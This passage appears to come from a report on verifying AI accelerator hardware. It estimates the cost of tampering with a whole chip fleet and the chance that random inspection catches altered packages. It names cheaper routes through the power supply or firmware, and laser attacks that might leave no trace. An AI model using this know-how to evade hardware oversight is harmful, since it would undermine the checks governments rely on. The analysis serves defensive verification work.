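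Even with a reliable attack, the owner would need a lot of labor to alter a whole fleet if every package had to be opened. If each accelerator took a technician one day and 10% broke, altering 10,000 of them would take about 40 person-years and destroy $30 million of hardware at the price assumed earlier. A state or a large company could afford that. Attacks through the power supply or a firmware flaw would be far cheaper to repeat, so they deserve more attention than the modest equipment they require would suggest.

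Large-scale tampering is also easier to discover than small-scale tampering if it leaves marks. If an owner had opened 1,000 of 10,000 packages and an inspector examined 50 at random, the chance of missing every altered one would be about 0.5%. This figure assumes the inspector can recognize a repaired package, and a laser attack through the exposed back of a die might leave nothing to find. A seal over the cooler and the back of the package would make that access visible too.
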